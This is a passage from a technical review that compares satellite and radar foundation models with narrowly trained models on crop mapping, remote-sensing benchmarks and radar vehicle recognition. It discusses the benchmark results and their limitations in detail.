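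Scores differed widely between countries. On cropland, the deployed model beat fine-tuned Presto only in Ethiopia, 0.692 to 0.683, and that gap could easily be due to chance because Ethiopia had only about 500 cropland points. The extra round of pretraining raised Presto's score to 0.732 there but lowered it in Nigeria and Tanzania. In Argentina, Presto beat the deployed model 0.910 to 0.745, but CatBoost on raw data scored 0.896. No model scored above 0.45 in Tanzania, where cropland boundaries are less distinct.

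### Millet and sorghum

On the random split, the crop class that gained the most was the rarest, millet and sorghum combined, which made up about 2% of the training labels. CatBoost reached an F1 of 0.415 on this class, fine-tuned Presto reached 0.530, and Presto with the extra pretraining reached 0.563. Presto trained from random weights reached only 0.429, so nearly all the improvement came from pretraining. The gain on maize, the most common crop, was 0.025.

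The test set contained only about 100 millet and sorghum points. With a recall near one half, the standard error is about $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100} = 0.05$. The models were tested on the same points, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable, but the size of the gain remains uncertain. These points also came from the random split, so they don't test whether Presto finds millet in a country without labels. Degerickx's *Operational Crop Mapping at Scale* lists millet and sorghum as separate crops in WorldCereal's planned global maps for 2024, but Butsko and colleagues' test combined the two, so it did not measure how well Presto separates them.

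### How the service uses Presto now

According to WorldCereal's documentation, the service now uses features computed by Presto instead of the expert features. A CatBoost classifier, which users can train on their own data, turns Presto's features into a map, so the last stage is still a narrow model. The scores in the table come from fine-tuning the whole Presto network, so they are only indirect evidence about this arrangement.

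In early use, the system still depended heavily on local labels. In November 2025, statisticians and agricultural researchers from Zambia, Zimbabwe and Malawi tried it at a workshop in Zambia. They used 7,600 crop samples from Zambia and 4,600 from Zimbabwe, according to NASA Harvest, the NASA food-security consortium whose researchers helped develop Presto. Participants could map some crops reliably but needed more samples for others. A third group of crops remained hard to distinguish, mainly because farmers grow several crops together in small fields, which is difficult to resolve even at 10 metres per pixel.

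### Weaker results on US farmland

*Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models for Agriculture Applications* (Shang, Das and Eldawy, 2026) tested three domain foundation models (Prithvi, SpectralGPT and SatMAE) on crops grown in 2024 and found much worse transfer over shorter distances.

In each of four states, they marked out three separate areas of 800 to 1,300 square kilometres. They fine-tuned each model on one area, used another to select the best version, and tested it on the third. The scores below are mIoU out of 100 over the crop classes only.

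| Model | Iowa | North Carolina | California | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi | 12.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| SpectralGPT | 10.9 | 26.0 | 7.5 | 23.7 |
| SatMAE | 45.7 | not run | not run | 3.2 |

All three models missed rare crops. None identified any winter wheat in any state, and only SpectralGPT scored above zero for sorghum, with 4.9 in North Carolina. Shang and colleagues conclude that the models perform much worse in new regions.

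The researchers did not report scores from the areas used for training, so their design can't measure that decline. They ran each model once and included no narrow model. They are also checking whether an error in matching class numbers explains SatMAE's gap between Iowa and Minnesota. Prithvi's results look suspicious too. Its IoU on open water in North Carolina was 0.1, compared with 90.3 for SpectralGPT. Water is one of the easiest classes to recognise, so a problem in Prithvi's training is at least as likely an explanation as the change of region.

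*Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on Prithvi. The study ran the released 600-million-parameter crop model, which its developers had fine-tuned on US labels, unchanged at 37 sites in 12 countries. Average accuracy was 0.65 in the United States, 0.55 in South America, 0.46 in Canada and 0.40 in Europe. The model did worst on rare crops, as in the four-state test.

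### Pretraining on one region or on the whole world

If models transfer poorly between regions, pretraining on the region of interest might help. Madadikhaljan, Prexl and Schmitt tested this in a 2026 conference paper, *Geolocation-Aware Pretraining Strategies for Globally Applicable Remote Sensing Foundation Models*, though on buildings and tree height instead of crops. They pretrained the same 86-million-parameter masked autoencoder on 100,000 Sentinel-2 samples, drawn either from all three study regions (Africa, Europe and the United States) or from just one. They then froze the encoder and trained the remaining layers on 3,000 labelled samples.

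For outlining buildings in the United States, the regional model reached an IoU of 0.68 and the global model 0.66. In Africa, the regional model scored 0.65 and the global model 0.67 when both used African labels. The best African score, 0.68, came from a global model with some further pretraining on African images. Across the regions, the regional strategies gained an average of only 0.013. There were no repeated runs to show whether so small a difference is reliable.

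Pretraining of any kind mattered much more. Without it, the models trained on local labels scored 0.59 in Africa, 0.55 in Europe and 0.57 in the United States, 0.08 to 0.11 below the best pretrained model in each region. In WorldCereal's test, too, pretraining helped a lot, while an extra round on the service's own data helped little.

### Input, size and labels

Differences in input, model size and labels could explain why Presto transferred better than Prithvi. No study here ran both models on the same test, so the evidence is indirect.

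Presto received a long monthly record in WorldCereal, while Prithvi's crop model takes images from three dates. Kolluru and colleagues tested how much the choice of dates matters by running Prithvi at eight sites, once with images from the growing season and once with images from outside it. At Urbana, Illinois, accuracy fell from 0.76 with the growing-season images to 0.10 with the others. The model's average confidence fell only from 0.78 to 0.57, so a user in a country without labels would have had little warning of the errors. A full-year record avoids this problem because nobody has to pick the dates.

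Kolluru and colleagues attribute much of the decline between continents to timing. Their experiment does not fully support this, because their European and US images came from much the same months. A suitable input is also not enough on its own. In the four-state test, Prithvi was the only model whose original input layer matched the data, but it scored below SpectralGPT on crops in every state except Iowa.

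Presto is by far the smaller model, so size does not explain its advantage. Within one model family, however, larger models tend to score higher. Doubling the width of Presto's encoder raised its F1 on a validation task from 0.665 to 0.687. The newer Prithvi beat the older one by 0.055 in the United States and 0.105 in Europe, but it also had broader pretraining data.

The spread of the labels across places and years probably matters more than their number. At 10 metres per pixel, each training area in the four-state test contained 8 to 13 million pixels, several times as many as WorldCereal's 1.3 million points. But the pixels in each area were adjacent and recorded in a single year. WorldCereal's points covered five years and 176 countries, and the training set still included Belgium and other European countries when Spain was held out.

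Presto lost accuracy when Degerickx, Butsko and colleagues, in *WorldCereal*, trained it on crop labels from France and tested it in Latvia, more than 2,500 kilometres away. Its F1 was 0.82 in France in a year without training labels, but 0.65 in Latvia. Adding 500 Latvian samples raised the Latvian score to 0.73, and adding 3,000 raised it to 0.79. They did not run a narrow model alongside it, so the test doesn't show how many local labels CatBoost would have needed to reach the same score. They expect that global models will rarely match systems built for one country, especially on crops of national importance.

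## What benchmark comparisons of satellite models can and cannot show

The WorldCereal test compared models on one mapping service. Benchmarks test many models on the same tasks under common rules, so they should better show whether domain foundation models generally beat narrow ones. But the results have varied with the strength of the narrow baseline and how each study adapted the pretrained models.

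### An automated search for strong narrow models

By 2024, many developers of satellite foundation models were comparing them only with other foundation models. Xu and colleagues called this a "comparison echo chamber" and set out to build narrow models strong enough for a fair test.

Engineers normally adapt a network to each task by trial and error. Xu and colleagues had more than fifty tasks, in genomics and forecasting as well as satellite imaging, so they automated this with a procedure called DASHA. It starts from a standard convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. For every layer, the search picks the kernel's size and its dilation, which is the spacing between the pixels it reads. A 3 × 3 kernel with a dilation of 2 reads nine pixels spread over a 5 × 5 area, without needing extra weights. The candidate designs share one set of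 weights during the search, so searching takes less time than training the chosen network. DASHA then tries 200 combinations of training settings, stops the weak ones early and trains the best network in full.

The satellite comparison covered nine tasks in which models label whole images, for example by crop or by whether they contain a brick kiln. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned 11 pretrained models on each task and trained four narrow models. The table lists some of these 15. The score is a model's average accuracy across the tasks, with mean average precision used instead where an image can have several labels. The rank is the model's average place among the 15.

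| Model | Kind | Parameters (millions) | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOFA-Large | Domain | 337 | 78.80 | 3.50 |
| CROMA-Large | Domain | 312 | 78.03 | 5.44 |
| DASHA | Narrow | up to 32 | 77.85 | 6.06 |
| SatMAE-Large | Domain | 303 | 77.75 | 7.56 |
| Clay | Domain | 92 | 77.33 | 7.50 |
| Swin-Base | Pretrained on photographs | 87 | 76.69 | 8.72 |
| U-Net | Narrow | 17 | 75.73 | 9.94 |
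| Wide ResNet | Narrow | 17 | 73.97 | 12.89 |

DASHA beat eight of the 11 pretrained models and scored within a point of the best one, which has about ten times as many parameters. However, all 11 had a higher average score than U-Net and the two other standard networks. If Xu and colleagues had compared the pretrained models only with those three networks, they would have concluded that foundation models perform better.

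The averages also understate how much the models differed on the harder tasks. On three of the nine tasks, every model with a published score got between 96 and 99.1. On a harder task, sorting places into 62 types, SatMAE-Large scored 59.9, DASHA 57.2 and U-Net 46.1. Swin-Base, which was pretrained on photographs, scored highest on identifying the cause of forest loss, with 59.8 against 57.2 for DASHA and 52.0 for CROMA-Large. CROMA takes 12 bands and that dataset has six, so Xu and colleagues filled the missing ones with zeros, which may have lowered its score.

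When the comparison was repeated with a fifth of the labels, a setting where pretraining should help most, only one of the leading satellite foundation models outperformed the narrow one.

The tuning was unequal and could have favoured either side. The foundation models' learning rate was chosen from four options without separate validation data, which follows their developers' practice and tends to inflate scores. DASHA searched far more settings but chose among them using validation data. However, the foundation models consistently scored below their published figures in Xu and colleagues' reruns, so a better training recipe might have raised their scores.

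Newer models have since done better. *GEO-Bench-2* (Simumba, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that TerraMind, which was trained on radar and optical images along with maps of elevation and land cover, was the first domain model to beat simpler baselines convincingly with its encoder frozen. *SkySense V2* (2025) reports that pretraining clearly improved the model on all three datasets tested. However, the comparison was with the same network trained from random weights, and an engineer training a model for a single task would rarely choose a network designed for pretraining. In the WorldCereal test, for example, Presto without pretraining did worse on cropland than the service's existing CatBoost model.

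### Equal tuning for fourteen models

Simumba and colleagues designed their benchmark to avoid several of these problems. They chose 19 datasets from 35 candidates and dropped those that no longer separated good models from weak ones, including the flood dataset Sen1Floods11. The tasks include classifying tree species, outlining buildings and detecting birds.

Simumba and colleagues tuned each of 14 models on each dataset with 16 trials, or ten for object detection, over the same ranges of learning rate and batch size. Each trial retrained all of the model's weights. They chose the best setting on validation data, trained the model five more times with different random seeds, and averaged the test results. Because accuracy and average precision are not comparable, they rescaled each dataset's scores so that the worst result counted as 0 and the best as 1. They then ranked the models within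 groups of datasets that share a property. The table gives ranks out of 14 for eight of the models.

| Model | Pretraining images | Finer than 10 m | Colour or near infrared | Needs extra bands | Several dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraMind Large | Satellite, many bands | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Prithvi 2.0 (600M) | Satellite, six bands | 8 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Clay | Satellite and aerial | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
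| DINOv3 ConvNeXt | Web images | 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| ConvNeXt-XLarge | Photographs | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | Photographs | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| DINOv3 satellite | Satellite, colour only | 1 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| ResNet-50 | Photographs | 12 | 13 | 14 | 14 |

Simumba and colleagues report that models pretrained on natural images excel on high-resolution tasks, while satellite models lead where extra bands matter. Their table supports the second claim, but the first needs a qualification because the satellite version of DINOv3 ranked first on high-resolution images. That model was trained on high-resolution colour images, and it ranked 11th where extra bands mattered. How closely the training images resemble the images in use seems to matter more than whether they are satellite or natural images.

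Ranks can also exaggerate differences. In the group that needs extra bands, the three ConvNeXt models, which are modern convolutional networks, came fourth, fifth and sixth, but their rescaled scores were close to the leaders'. The gap was clearer on burn scars and French crops, where models using all the bands led colour-only ones by up to 10%. When Simumba and colleagues restricted the satellite models to red, green and blue, the models' scores fell most on burn scars.

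All 14 models were pretrained, so the benchmark doesn't test any model trained from scratch. Even the "simpler models" that domain models consistently beat were ResNet-50s pretrained on photographs or satellite images. It remains unknown how a U-Net or a DASHA network would do with the same 16 trials.

This gap also affects the finding about extra bands. The models pretrained on photographs used only colour, while TerraMind, Prithvi and Clay had both satellite pretraining and the extra bands. A narrow network can use every band without any pretraining, as DeepLabv3+ did when it beat the first Prithvi on burn scars. Without such a network in the comparison, the benchmark can't separate the value of the bands from the value of pretraining on them. *GeoCrossBench* (2025), which tests models on unfamiliar combinations of bands, cites Xu and colleagues' result, but the supervised baselines it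 describes are also pretrained on photographs.

### Whether satellite tasks need satellite pretraining

*Rethinking Electro-Optical Vision Foundation Models for Remote Sensing Retrieval* (2026) notes that most studies assumed a model for satellite images should learn from satellite images, and compared satellite-pretrained models mainly with one another.

Vanyan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?*, ran a more controlled test. They pretrained a model on 2.1 million satellite and aerial image tiles using iBOT, a view-matching method that also fills in hidden patches. They compared it with an iBOT model of the same size pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Two of the test tasks involved recognising types of scene, and two involved finding changes between a pair of images. To imitate a cheaper satellite, they blurred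 the test images by factors of two, four and eight, then combined the results into one score out of 100.

| Task, every weight retrained | iBOT, photographs | iBOT, satellite | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESISC45 (scene types) | 66.3 | 66.2 | 66.3 |
| UC Merced (scene types) | 86.2 | 82.9 | 91.8 |
| LEVIR-CD (new buildings) | 63.3 | 65.2 | 69.1 |
| CDD (seasonal image pairs) | 87.0 | 87.7 | 83.5 |

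Satellite pretraining gave no consistent advantage. It helped slightly with change detection and hurt performance on one scene task. On LEVIR-CD, the difference was within the variation between runs. Adding blurred images to the fine-tuning data took far less compute and helped more, raising the LEVIR-CD score by 15 to 19 points.

The study used only colour images, most of them sharp, and models with fewer than 100 million parameters. Models pretrained on photographs should do well under those conditions, as they did in Simumba and colleagues' benchmark, so the result is weak evidence of how models would perform on crops in a 13-band image.

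Siméoni and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter versions of DINOv3, one pretrained on web images and the other on satellite images. On six segmentation tasks from the original GEO-Bench, the web version averaged 75.9 and the satellite version 75.0. The web version was clearly better at outlining trees (66.4 against 62.6), and the satellite version was slightly better on one crop dataset (37.6 against 36.8). *DINO Soars* (2026) takes this as a sign that general pretraining can surpass domain-specific training. A lead of 0.9 points is weak evidence for that, but the results do show that a model can do well on satellite tasks without specialised pretraining. Simumba and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 did not surpass Prithvi 2.0, a model a tenth of its size, at classifying crops.

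Mansour, Walther and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view with models that take prompts in *Investigating the Generalizability of Segment Anything Model for Large-Scale Geospatial Segmentation*. The models outlined buildings in aerial images at 40 centimetres per pixel and surface water in Sentinel-2 images at about 10 metres. Satellite-trained versions of CLIP and SAM helped in some settings, but the researchers judged them "neither required nor always useful" compared with combining general models or adapting them lightly. They suggest adding more satellite images to the training of general models instead of building separate ones.

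### Fewer labels and frozen encoders

*PANGAEA* compares 12 pretrained encoders with two models trained from scratch, a U-Net and a vision transformer, which used all the available bands. The 11 datasets cover mapping tasks such as marine debris, building damage and forest biomass. The pretrained encoders stayed frozen, and only a decoder, the part that turns features into a map, learned from the labels. The table counts the datasets on which U-Net and CROMA, a domain model pretrained on paired radar and optical images, finished in the top two. The last column counts those on which a model trained from scratch came first.

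| Share of labels | U-Net in top two | CROMA in top two | Trained from scratch came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 50% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 10% | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The developers attribute the shift to the broad data that foundation models were pretrained on, and some of the drops in score fit that explanation. On crops in South Sudan, U-Net fell from 47.6 with all the labels to 13.9 with a tenth of them, while the best pretrained encoder still reached 38.4. But with 10% of the labels, CROMA came first on only one dataset, and models trained from scratch still came first on four. Three of those four wins went to the transformer, although transformers usually need more labels than convolutional networks.

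Some of the scores look unstable. On a dataset of small farm fields, CROMA scored 25.7 with all the labels, 28.2 with half and 38.5 with a tenth. Adding labels should not lower the score this much, so something in the training or the scoring probably went wrong. For French crops, CROMA scored 32.3 in the main results and 38.5 in a separate comparison of ways to combine data from different dates, apparently with the same set-up. The higher score would tie it with the top-ranked transformer.

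Fine-tuning the encoders also changed the rankings. On land cover in Chinese cities, fine-tuning all the weights lowered the score of RemoteCLIP, a satellite version of CLIP, from 69.2 to 55.6 and raised DOFA's from 43.8 to 63.7. On French crops, the narrow model, a transformer trained from scratch, scored 38.5, while the best frozen encoder in the main results scored 36.2. That encoder reached 44.0 after fine-tuning, so the narrow model led only while the encoders were frozen.

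Tuning can easily change which model scores higher, as it did twice on burn scars. With a frozen encoder, Prithvi scored 83.6, below U-Net's 84.5. Fine-tuning raised Prithvi to 85.5, and tuning U-Net's learning rate then raised U-Net to 85.7.

*PANGAEA* found no consistent benefit from fine-tuning, but Simumba and colleagues found that fine-tuned encoders consistently outperformed frozen ones and that the gain varied between models. In their tests, freezing the encoders reversed the ranking of more than 20% of model pairs. The results may differ because Simumba's team tuned the learning rate for each model and dataset, since a rate that is too high can destroy what an encoder learned in pretraining.

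Romero, Lv and Karimzadeh (2026), in *How do Self-Supervised Remote Sensing Vision Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested six satellite models and also found that the ranking depended on the test setup. With 10% of the flood labels and frozen encoders, an encoder pretrained with the MoCo method came first with 84.8 and one pretrained with the original DINO came last with 80.3. After full fine-tuning, the DINO encoder led with 84.7 and the MoCo encoder dropped to 82.2. The two encoders were the same size and were pretrained on the same images. With all the labels, the six fine-tuned models were within 1.2 points of one another.

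A transformer pretrained on ImageNet gained even more from fine-tuning. Romero and colleagues adapted it to 13 bands by repeating its colour weights. With frozen weights and a tenth of the French crop labels, it scored 23.9, while the satellite models averaged 37.3. After fine-tuning, it scored 41.0, against their average of 41.7. The measured benefit of satellite pretraining was therefore large with frozen weights but almost zero after fine-tuning, and a study that used only one of these methods would have missed the difference.

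Other parts of the set-up can matter as much. Replacing a single image date with a learned combination of dates added 23.8 points on French crops, several times the gap between the best and worst encoders. The simplest decoder often matched the standard one, despite having 5 to 20 times fewer weights. TerraMind ranked near the top on most tasks but last of seven on small farm fields, scoring 12.5 against the leader's 37.1.

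### Published scores that disagree

Each of these studies ran its own experiments. Papers that introduce new models often take some of the competing models' scores from earlier papers. Those comparisons are valid only if different teams get similar results from the same model.

In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) audited 152 papers from 2019 to 2025. They used language models to extract 11,488 results, and one author checked the cases where two extractions disagreed. In 252 cases, more than one paper reported a result for the same model, dataset, metric and general method of adaptation. The reported results differed by at least 5 points in 47 of these cases, by at least 10 in 18 and by more than 20 in six.

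On a dataset of cashew plantations, one paper reports an mIoU of 30.1 for CROMA and another reports 62.2. Corley and colleagues could not establish whether the two teams used the same decoder, so the scores may come from different experiments. Their analysis therefore shows that a reader can't tell from the papers why the numbers differ, but it doesn't show that 47 results failed to replicate.

The median disagreement was only 0.1 points, but papers may copy scores from one another, and copied scores agree even when they are wrong. Corley and colleagues recommend marking each baseline as copied or rerun.

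The audit left out baselines trained from scratch, so it doesn't measure how often scores for narrow models disagree. Three teams trained U-Nets on Prithvi's crop dataset and got scores as much as ten points apart, which suggests that narrow models' scores can differ just as much.

Later comparisons have dropped one of the narrow models' wins in *PANGAEA*, U-Net's first place on the forest biomass dataset when trained with all the labels. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2026) repeated *PANGAEA*'s tests three times per model but excluded that dataset because the results were not reproducible enough. TerraMind's developers had also left it out, on the advice of *PANGAEA*'s team.

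Scores for the same model are hard to compare, and it is often unclear why one model outscores another. Among the 126 papers that named their pretraining data, 94 used a combination that no other paper used. When a new model has both a new design and new data, a higher score could come from either or both. Together, the papers used 401 different benchmarks, and about a third of the papers tested on none of the ten most popular.

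Claims that foundation models outperform narrow models, or the reverse, need more support than they usually get. If a paper reports that a new foundation model beats a U-Net by three points, but takes the U-Net's score from another paper, the difference may come entirely from how the two experiments were set up. A convincing test would tune both models in the same experiment and repeat the runs.

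The same standard applies to claims that narrow models win. Xu et al. showed that a well-tuned narrow network could nearly match the best satellite models of 2024 at labelling whole images, and *PANGAEA* showed that U-Net often beat frozen encoders at mapping. Neither result shows that narrow models beat a fine-tuned TerraMind. Simumba et al. and Romero et al. tested TerraMind but did not compare it with a model trained from scratch.

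Even a careful ranking may not hold in a new region. *PANGAEA* also tested the land-cover models on regions of China absent from the training data, where the mix of classes differed. Every model's score fell by 45% to 67%. RemoteCLIP still led with 36.5, followed by two other models pretrained on high-resolution images, and U-Net came fourth with 30.1. CROMA, the strongest model when labels were scarce, scored 18.4. Simumba and colleagues acknowledge that their own datasets lean towards Europe and North America.

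Someone mapping another region would therefore need to test a few candidate models, including a well-tuned narrow one, on local images. Corley and colleagues found that 39% of the papers had released no model weights, so outsiders can't run that test on many of the published models.

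## Recognising vehicles and ships in radar images

Most of the satellite comparisons tested models on labelling every pixel of a map. Military and maritime users of radar more often want to know what a single object is. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides that job into detection, which finds the places in a large image that may contain a target, and classification, which names the target. Most comparisons of narrow and pretrained models cover only classification. They use chips, small images cut out around one vehicle or ship, so their scores don't reflect the targets a detector would miss or the false alarms it would raise.

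Narrow models still dominate this field. *ARMOR* (2026) describes convolutional networks as the most widely used approach. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) object in *SARatrX* that, with narrow models, every new kind of target needs its own model and expert-labelled images. Their alternative, SARATR-X, is one encoder pretrained without labels on 180,000 radar images from 14 public datasets and then adapted to each task. It learns by masked modelling, predicting intensity gradients (roughly, the edges in the image) instead of raw pixels because speckle makes individual pixel values unreliable.

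### MSTAR, where small networks score near 100%

The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released the MSTAR radar image dataset in the 1990s. It shows ten types of military vehicle, such as the T-72 tank, parked on grass, at 0.3-metre resolution. Researchers usually train models on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test them on images taken at 15°. The depression angle is how steeply the radar points down at the target.

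*SAIPAS* (2025) lists five convolutional networks that were trained on 70% of the MSTAR images and scored between 98.8% and 99.7%. One of them, A-ConvNet, a small network designed for radar targets, reached 99.6%. These scores leave almost no room for a large pretrained model to do better.

Small networks don't always reach that level. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a small network from scratch with the usual split by angle, and it averaged 80.6%. A larger ConvNeXt, pretrained on photographs, averaged 99.1%. The training recipe may explain part of the gap between this small network and A-ConvNet, because the *SAIPAS* training data included rotated, rescaled and noisier copies of the images. The split may also contribute, because neighbouring views of a vehicle are nearly identical, and dividing the whole set into 70%, 20% and 10% probably put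 some of them in both the training and test data.

A high MSTAR score is also weaker evidence of vehicle recognition than it seems, because a network can score well by recognising the ground. Shaya set the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 chip to zero, which removed the vehicle and left a thin frame of ground. ConvNeXt, trained and tested on these frames, still classified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Researchers had reported as early as 2004 that MSTAR's training and test images share the same background clutter.

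### ATRNet-STAR and its extended operating conditions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of the studies in this field still rely on MSTAR. They built a harder dataset at China's National University of Defense Technology, where the same group developed SARATR-X. A drone imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle, from mini cars to heavy trucks, in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. It recorded in two frequency bands and four polarizations, at four depression angles. The dataset has 194,324 images, although Shaya points out that this total counts each view twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

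Two of the benchmark's seven splits use similar conditions for training and testing. The other five, called extended operating conditions, each change one factor between training and testing. The table gives accuracy for three of the ten networks that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Split | Training data → test data | HDANet (narrow) | ConvNeXt (pretrained on photographs) | SARATR-X (pretrained on radar) |
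|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC-40 | Random 70/30 split of all images | 89.1 | 96.0 | 96.4 |
| SOC-50 | Similar, with MSTAR's ten vehicles added and fewer images per type | 63.7 | 81.6 | 85.2 |
| Scene | Sandstone and bare soil → city, factory and woodland | 33.6 | 16.5 | 19.5 |
| Depression | 15° → 30°, 45° and 60° | 32.9 | 43.1 | 39.9 |
| Azimuth | 60° of viewing directions → the other 300° | 16.4 | 21.1 | 26.4 |
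| Band | X band → Ku band | 79.5 | 88.4 | 89.2 |
| Polarization | One polarization → the other three | 63.1 | 83.1 | 84.6 |

HDANet is a network designed for vehicles in radar images, and it learns to outline the vehicle as well as identify it. Liu and colleagues loaded pretrained weights into seven of their ten networks, but not into HDANet. It did worse than SARATR-X on six of the seven splits, often by a wide margin, and better on the split where the scene changed.

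The other two networks without pretrained weights also outperformed the pretrained ones when the scene changed. Both use the phase of the radar echo as well as its strength, and they scored 26.1% and 29.7%, while the seven pretrained networks scored between 12.9% and 21.6%. The reason may be design rather than the lack of pretraining, since phase and outlining both help to separate a vehicle from its surroundings. In woodland, SARATR-X scored 2.7%, about what random guessing among 40 types would give, while HDANet scored 27.6%.

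The SOC-40 scores probably overstate every model's performance, because each drone pass produced near-copies in four polarizations and the random split can put them in both the training and test sets.

### Sixteen encoders with fixed features

Inkawhich's study at the Air Force Research Laboratory used all seven ATRNet-STAR splits and three tasks with MSTAR's vehicles. In two of the three tasks, the depression angle changed between training and test, by 2° in one and 13° in the other. The third, SAMPLE, used only synthetic radar images for training and only measured ones for testing.

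Nine of the 16 encoders had not been trained on radar images. Three were existing radar models: two versions of SARATR-X and the 11-million-parameter network, which Inkawhich had built earlier for few-label recognition and confuser rejection (refusing to name a vehicle outside the known types). Inkawhich made the other four by continuing the self-supervised training of the public 86-million-parameter DINOv2 on radar images.

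The base version of this radar DINOv2 was trained on about 110,000 images from nine public datasets. Six of the datasets show ships, and two contain simulated civilian vehicles. The extended version was also trained on the 68,000 training images of SOC-40, without their labels. The other two versions added about 1,300 synthetic SAMPLE images to these two training sets, which changed the average score by 0.1 points or less.

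The table shows accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier on fixed features.

| Task | DINOv3, 6.7 billion parameters | SARATR-X | 11-million-parameter network | Radar-trained DINOv2, base | Radar-trained DINOv2, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, 2° shift | 72.9 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 96.5 | 98.9 |
| MSTAR, 13° shift | 56.1 | 77.3 | 79.4 | 86.4 | 90.7 |
| SAMPLE, synthetic to measured | 33.4 | 48.3 | 65.0 | 59.5 | 72.9 |
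| SOC-40 | 44.0 | 56.6 | 84.7 | 84.1 | 96.7 |
| SOC-50 | 36.8 | 43.4 | 66.8 | 67.7 | 87.2 |
| Scene | 6.3 | 5.4 | 16.9 | 20.8 | 45.2 |
| Depression | 13.3 | 11.9 | 26.3 | 26.8 | 57.8 |
| Azimuth | 15.8 | 11.0 | 21.4 | 31.1 | 59.7 |
| Band | 35.6 | 42.7 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 93.4 |
| Polarization | 29.8 | 37.5 | 65.9 | 66.3 | 94.0 |
| Average | 34.4 | 43.2 | 60.3 | 61.6 | 79.6 |

Size helped the general models only a little. The 6.7-billion-parameter DINOv3 beat the 86-million-parameter DINOv2 by 4.9 points. Pretraining on optical satellite images didn't help. Of two DINOv3 models with 304 million parameters, the one pretrained on satellite images averaged 25.6% and the one pretrained on web images averaged 30.8%. Inkawhich suspects that encoders learn about scenes from satellite images and about objects from web images.

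A plot of the features shows that ordinary DINOv2 went wrong on the SAMPLE task by grouping images according to whether they were synthetic or measured. A measured tank therefore lay closer to other measured vehicles than to synthetic images of the same tank. After the extra radar training, the images grouped largely by vehicle type.

### Adaptation closes most of the gap

The fixed-feature test is the hardest for a general model. Inkawhich also tested four of the encoders with the other recipes, from a linear probe to full fine-tuning. These are the averages over the ten tasks.

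| Recipe | Ordinary DINOv2 | SARATR-X | Radar-trained DINOv2, base | Radar-trained DINOv2, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 29.5 | 43.2 | 61.6 | 79.6 |
| Linear probe | 36.6 | 42.7 | 54.7 | 75.3 |
| Multi-layer probe | 47.5 | 56.8 | 63.8 | 80.8 |
| LoRA | 71.7 | 71.3 | 73.5 | 84.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 70.5 | 75.1 | 74.4 | 79.1 |

The base radar-trained encoder led ordinary DINOv2 by 32.1 points with nearest neighbour, but by only 1.8 with LoRA. Someone who can fine-tune the encoder therefore loses little, on average, by starting from a model not trained on radar.

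The average obscures differences between datasets, though. With LoRA, ordinary DINOv2 beat SARATR-X on all seven ATRNet-STAR tasks, but SARATR-X won on all three tasks with MSTAR's vehicles. The largest gap was on SAMPLE, where SARATR-X scored 84.9% and DINOv2 58.8%. With full fine-tuning, SARATR-X reached 89.0% on that task, the best result of any encoder.

When no measured images are available for training, the quality of the synthetic images can matter as much as the choice of encoder. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) trained recognition models on simulated images of the same ten vehicles. Accuracy on measured images was 80.6% with one simulator, 86.4% with another and 87.9% with both.

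The extended encoder did worse with full fine-tuning than with LoRA, dropping from 66.0% to 43.7% on the azimuth task. Inkawhich used a learning rate of 0.001 for every trained recipe, which is high for retraining a whole transformer, so the full fine-tuning scores may be too low.

### Ten to 500 labels per vehicle type

Labelled radar images of a particular military vehicle can be very scarce. Inkawhich imitated this by drawing between 10 and 500 labelled chips per type from SOC-40, with ten random draws at each size, and testing on the full test set. With LoRA, the scores were:

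| Labelled chips per type | Ordinary DINOv2 | SARATR-X | Radar-trained DINOv2, base | Radar-trained DINOv2, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 22.1 | 51.7 |
| 25 | 25.3 | 23.3 | 34.2 | 65.4 |
| 50 | 39.7 | 35.2 | 45.5 | 74.3 |
| 100 | 61.5 | 52.1 | 60.5 | 82.7 |
| 250 | 82.7 | 75.4 | 79.6 | 91.6 |
| 500 | 91.8 | 88.2 | 90.1 | 96.1 |

The base radar encoder outperformed ordinary DINOv2 with 50 or fewer labels per type, but DINOv2 did better with 100, which is 4,000 labelled chips across the 40 types. Past that point, the general encoder apparently learns what it lacked from the labels, and its broader pretraining may start to help. SARATR-X came last at every size, which suggests that not all radar pretraining helps when labels are few.

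The crossover depends on whether the encoder can be adjusted. With a multi-layer probe on fixed features, the base radar encoder beat ordinary DINOv2 at every training-set size, with 49.0% against 29.6% at 100 labels per type. At ten labels per type, the base encoder reached 22.1% with LoRA, which is too low to rely on. Only the extended encoder exceeded 50%, and it had already been trained on unlabelled images of the same vehicles.

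### Where the gains come from

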